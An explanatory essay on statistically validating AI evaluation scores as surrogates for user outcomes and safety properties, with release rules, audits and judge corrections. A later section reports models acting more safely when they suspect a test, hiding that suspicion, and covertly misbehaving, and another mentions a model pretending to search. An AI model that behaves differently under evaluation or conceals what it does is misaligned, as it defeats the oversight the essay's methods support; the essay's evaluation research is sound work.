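| Individual-level | The score meets Prentice's condition within one trial | Score and outcome for the same users |
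| Trial-level | Changes that raise the score also improve the outcome | Both effects for many past changes |

A release decision depends on trial-level surrogacy, which is how well a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome. Developers can rarely check individual-level surrogacy, because the score comes from fixed test questions and the outcome comes from users.

Even individual-level surrogacy wouldn't justify releasing changes on scores alone. Schultzberg proves this with an example in which every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and a coin toss decides whether the change improves or worsens the outcome by 1 point. Within each change, the version a user gets affects their outcome only through their score, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. Yet a change does harm half the time, whether it raises the score by 1 point or 2.

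A second example shows the reverse, with each change affecting the outcome by exactly as much as it affects the score. A change's effect on the score therefore perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But Prentice's condition fails because individual users' scores contain random error, just as it can fail for a single cholesterol reading.

### From a log of past changes to a release rule

The method requires a log of past changes of the same kind, with each change's effect on the test score, its effect on the outcome in an A/B test, and the standard errors of both. As in the cancer trials, the recorded effects contain sampling error. Schultzberg corrects for it by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the recorded effects. The covariance needs no correction if the two sets of errors are unrelated, which is plausible when the test and the A/B test use different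 conversations.

His main example is an invented customer-support chatbot. The score is the share of replies that resolve a ticket correctly according to an AI judge. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is really solved, so that they don't need a human agent or come back within seven days. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the recorded variance is real. For the outcome, the true variance and the error are both 0.09, so half is real. A true R² of 0.6 then looks like

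0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and a developer who skipped the correction might throw away a fairly good surrogate.

The corrected log provides a forecast for the next change, if the true effects follow a bell curve. When a change raises the measured score by x points, its expected effect on the outcome is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of 0.216. (The 0.05 and 0.5 are the average effects of past changes.) To keep the risk of no improvement at or below 10%, the forecast must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277. This happens when x is at least 2.94 points. Developers release changes above that threshold, reject those below −3.02 and send everything in between to an A/B test.

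The rule releases 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so even with an R² of 0.6, four out of five changes still need an A/B test. At an R² of 0.3, the threshold for release rises to 4.84 points. The threshold falls to 2.36 points if a more precise test cuts the standard error of the score from 1 point to 0.5.

These figures assume that the developers know the true variances and covariance. When Schultzberg estimated them from simulated logs of 100 changes each, a rule designed to keep harmful or useless releases under 5% exceeded that limit for 20% of the logs. With 400 changes per log, it exceeded the limit for 6%.

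### A judge that is harder on new answers

An AI judge can make mistakes without causing a problem. If it passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, regardless of which version wrote them, it shrinks every measured effect by 15% and leaves the R² unchanged.

The trouble starts when the judge treats the versions differently. Say a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but also alters the chatbot's style, and the judge now passes only 87% of good answers. The pass rates are:

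- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

If the judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new answers, a true gain of 2 points is measured as a loss of 0.25. Adding test questions makes that figure more precise but doesn't correct the error. If the developer knows only that the judge's accuracy could differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

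Human judges' error rates can also change between versions, as they did for Wen, Zhong and colleagues' raters when tuning made wrong answers more convincing. The remedy is to check a sample of answers from both versions against reliable labels and estimate the judge's error rates for each version separately.

### Two kinds of change in one log

A developer with a short log may want to combine different kinds of change, such as new prompts and new models. This can produce a strong relation where none exists. Imagine that one kind of change lowers both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and another raises both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. In the combined log, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so

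R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The developer can use the score only to identify the kind of change, which they already knew. Malik and colleagues' three deliberately bad reward models inflated a correlation in much the same way.

Schultzberg also simulated a more realistic mixture of two kinds of changes. The R² was 0.72 for the first kind, 0.02 for the second, and 0.27 for both combined. A rule fitted to the combined log and set at 5% risk released about a tenth of the second kind, and 10.6% of those releases failed to help users. Developers therefore have to define the intervention class before they look at the results.

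### Why released changes need audits

Once the rule is in use, developers release changes with very high scores untested and run A/B tests only on those with middling scores. They therefore no longer learn how the very high-scoring changes affect users. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data can look exactly as they would if the rule still worked, whatever the true share of harmful releases.

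He simulated a case in which, from the seventh period on, gains in the score beyond 2 points made the outcome worse, as they might if developers had learned to exploit the judge. The share of releases that failed to help users reached 31%, against a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

The solution is to audit a random share of the releases by running A/B tests on them anyway. With 40% audited, the developers detected the problem in 96% of the simulations, typically 3.5 periods after it began. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because only a small share of users stay on the old version.

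### Headlines and bank customers

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked.

The corrected R² was 0.023. To keep the risk at 10%, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. Most of the variation in both measurements was real, so noise wasn't the main reason. But the judge was rating informativeness, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. The result shows that the rule can prevent releases based on an unsuitable score, but it provides little evidence about how a better-matched score would perform.

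Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the same archive in a companion paper, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, to test language models as substitutes for readers. The models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people. The researchers closed the gap by calibrating the responses against human data, but they concluded that evaluating a new kind of change still requires human outcomes.

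Results from Nubank are more encouraging. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple chatbot for questions about card deliveries with ten later versions. Versions that failed fewer offline tests got better ratings from customers. The two with the largest offline gains, 20 to 25 points, raised a standard satisfaction score by 37 points, while one that barely improved offline had little effect on satisfaction.

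However, later versions mostly built on earlier ones, and Gupta and colleagues measured every gain from the original. If a chatbot improves steadily on both measures, its total gains will rise together even if the gains from one version to the next are unrelated. A release decision is usually about the gain from the current version to the next. The team also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so the log doesn't show how those would have done.

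The outcomes in Schultzberg's paper are user metrics, such as clicks, revenue and solved problems. A rule built on them would probably have approved the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because users seemed to like it.

### A proposed validation for one safety property

The same method could validate a preference score against a safety property, by using that property as the outcome. Nobody seems to have done this, so what follows is a proposal. A good first property to test would be whether a model sticks to the facts when a user gets them wrong, because preference tuning can plausibly weaken this behavior and the right answers are known.

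The developer first writes down the **intervention class**. It could be one round of DPO on SFT versions of a single model family, with fixed instructions to raters and an upper limit on β. The changes should vary within those limits as real ones do, for example in their prompts and preference data. PPO, another model family or a higher β would need separate validation.

The developer can conclude more from a larger number of changes. With 10 changes, an estimated R² of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.89, even without measurement error. With 40 changes, the interval would be 0.37 to 0.77, and with 100, 0.47 to 0.71. Forty changes would be enough to discard a poor score, but a release rule needs at least 100, the smallest number in Schultzberg's simulations.

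Training also depends on a random **seed**, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. The developer should run 10 of the first 40 changes three times each and the other 30 once, which makes 60 runs but still counts as 40 changes. If truthfulness varies as much between seeds as between changes, a trial run of a recipe is a poor guide to the final model.

For the **outcome test**, the model answers 2,000 new questions in its own words. The user states a false belief in half of them and a true one in the rest. Endorsing a falsehood and rejecting a truth both count as errors, so a model can't do well by always disagreeing. An AI judge marks the answers, and people check 100 random ones from each model. If the error rate is around 20%, the standard error of a before-and-after difference is at most 1.3 points. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 3 points, they account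 for about 85% of the variance in the measured differences. With 200 questions, they would account for only 36%.

The preference score must come from different prompts than the truthfulness score. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.5, and a true R² of 0.60 came out as 0.98. Preference raters also shouldn't see any truthfulness results. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to rate how well coding agents worked. The judge could tell a successful result from an unsuccessful one 73% of the time, and about 83% when it also saw the result of a preliminary check.

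The threshold could be very demanding. In an invented example, tuning raises the win rate against the starting model by 6 points on average and lowers truthfulness by 1 point. The standard deviations between changes are 4 and 3 points respectively, and the standard error of the win rate is 1.5 points.

| R² | Gain in win rate needed for a 5% risk | Changes that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14.6 points | 2% |
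| 0.85 | 11.8 points | 9% |

Even if a preference score were as good a surrogate as disease-free survival is in colon cancer, fewer than one change in ten would pass. The developer could instead limit the risk of losing more than 2 points of truthfulness. At an R² of 0.60, this would lower the threshold to 10.7 points, and about one change in seven would pass. Schultzberg's rule controls only the chance of failing to improve the outcome, so the developer has to decide separately how large a loss is acceptable.

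Finally, the developer would run the truthfulness test on a random share of the changes released on the score alone. There would be so few of these changes that the developer could audit every one.

### Cost, rare failures and recognized tests

Measuring a win rate with a standard error of 1.5 points takes about 1,100 comparisons, so 60 runs would need about 67,000, more than five times as many as Frick and colleagues collected. Using the average score from a reward model would take much less work, but that score is a different surrogate and would have to be validated separately.

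A company could do less training by using changes it has already tested. But many companies A/B test a change only if it first passes some informal check, and a log of such changes can be very misleading. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this filtering makes a true R² of 0.6 look like 1, because the remaining changes vary so little that subtracting the noise removes too much.

Rare, severe failures are a harder problem. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 answers, a test with 2,000 questions has a 2% chance of catching it. A developer would need over two million answers from each version to detect that tuning had doubled the rate. A preference score validated on common errors provides no assurance about these rare failures, which may have different causes.

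Some methods can estimate rare failures from fewer answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how the chance of failure grows from the riskiest 1% of prompts to the riskiest 0.1%, and extends the trend to the riskiest 0.001%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) devotes more of its sampling to half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. Either method could supply the outcome for a validation, but the validation would then have to correct for that method's errors too.

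Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. That is only a correlation, but *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), however, cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight models.

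Developers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If tuning makes a model better at spotting tests, its measured truthfulness could rise while users get the same answers as before. Like a judge that grades the new version too leniently, this would inflate the new version's score, but checking against human labels wouldn't reveal the error because the test answers really would be better.

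### Testing the safety property at every release

A developer can measure the safety property for each release instead of validating a surrogate. OpenAI does this with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write another. An AI grader then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The researchers used the results to forecast how often each kind would occur, and after release they compared the forecasts with the rates in actual use.

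They focused mainly on behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7, about as well as chance. So a direct safety test can be a poor surrogate for behavior in use, and the proposed truthfulness test would need a similar check.

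Simulation also avoids most of the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of those from traditional tests.

The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to use a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 behaviors, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming the old rates would continue. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

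Despite these faults, direct measurement is usually the better choice for a property like truthfulness. It needs no log of 100 past changes, and it still works when a developer tries a new training method. A validated preference score would be more useful for narrowing down hundreds of candidate models before the developer tests the best few directly.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

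Direct measurement takes a lot of labor if people have to check every answer. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, reduces that labor by combining many automated judgments with a few reliable ones. Suppose an AI judge rates 90% of 2,000 answers as true. People check a random 100 of the 2,000 and find 80 true, but the judge had rated 92 of those 100 as true. The judge's rate was 12 points too high on that sample, so the basic corrected estimate is 90% − 12 points = 78%. The margin of error must include the uncertainty in those 12 points.

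Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect this method to older statistical work on surrogates. Their version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative, so with enough data the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. How much the judge helps depends on ρ, its correlation with the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

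effective number of labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

where n is the number of human labels and N the total number of answers. With 100 labels, 2,000 answers and a ρ² of 0.6, the result is as precise as one from 233 human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random labels for each version and a ρ² of at least 0.4.

The correction can still be necessary when AI judges agree closely with human raters. Arawjo had six AI judges score 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores agreed well with the human scores, but showed a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002) where the human scores did not (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant.

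A preference score would serve this purpose very poorly. For the hypothetical chatbot whose users approved of 70% of true answers and 50% of false ones, the squared correlation (ρ²) between approval and truth is about 0.03. Adding users' approvals to 100 human labels would make them about as informative as 103 human labels alone.

The correction needs new labels for every release, but it doesn't rely on the next change behaving like past ones. It works only for properties that people can judge when they read an answer. Nobody can label harm before release if it takes months to appear, so a log of past changes with long follow-up would be much more useful for such harm.
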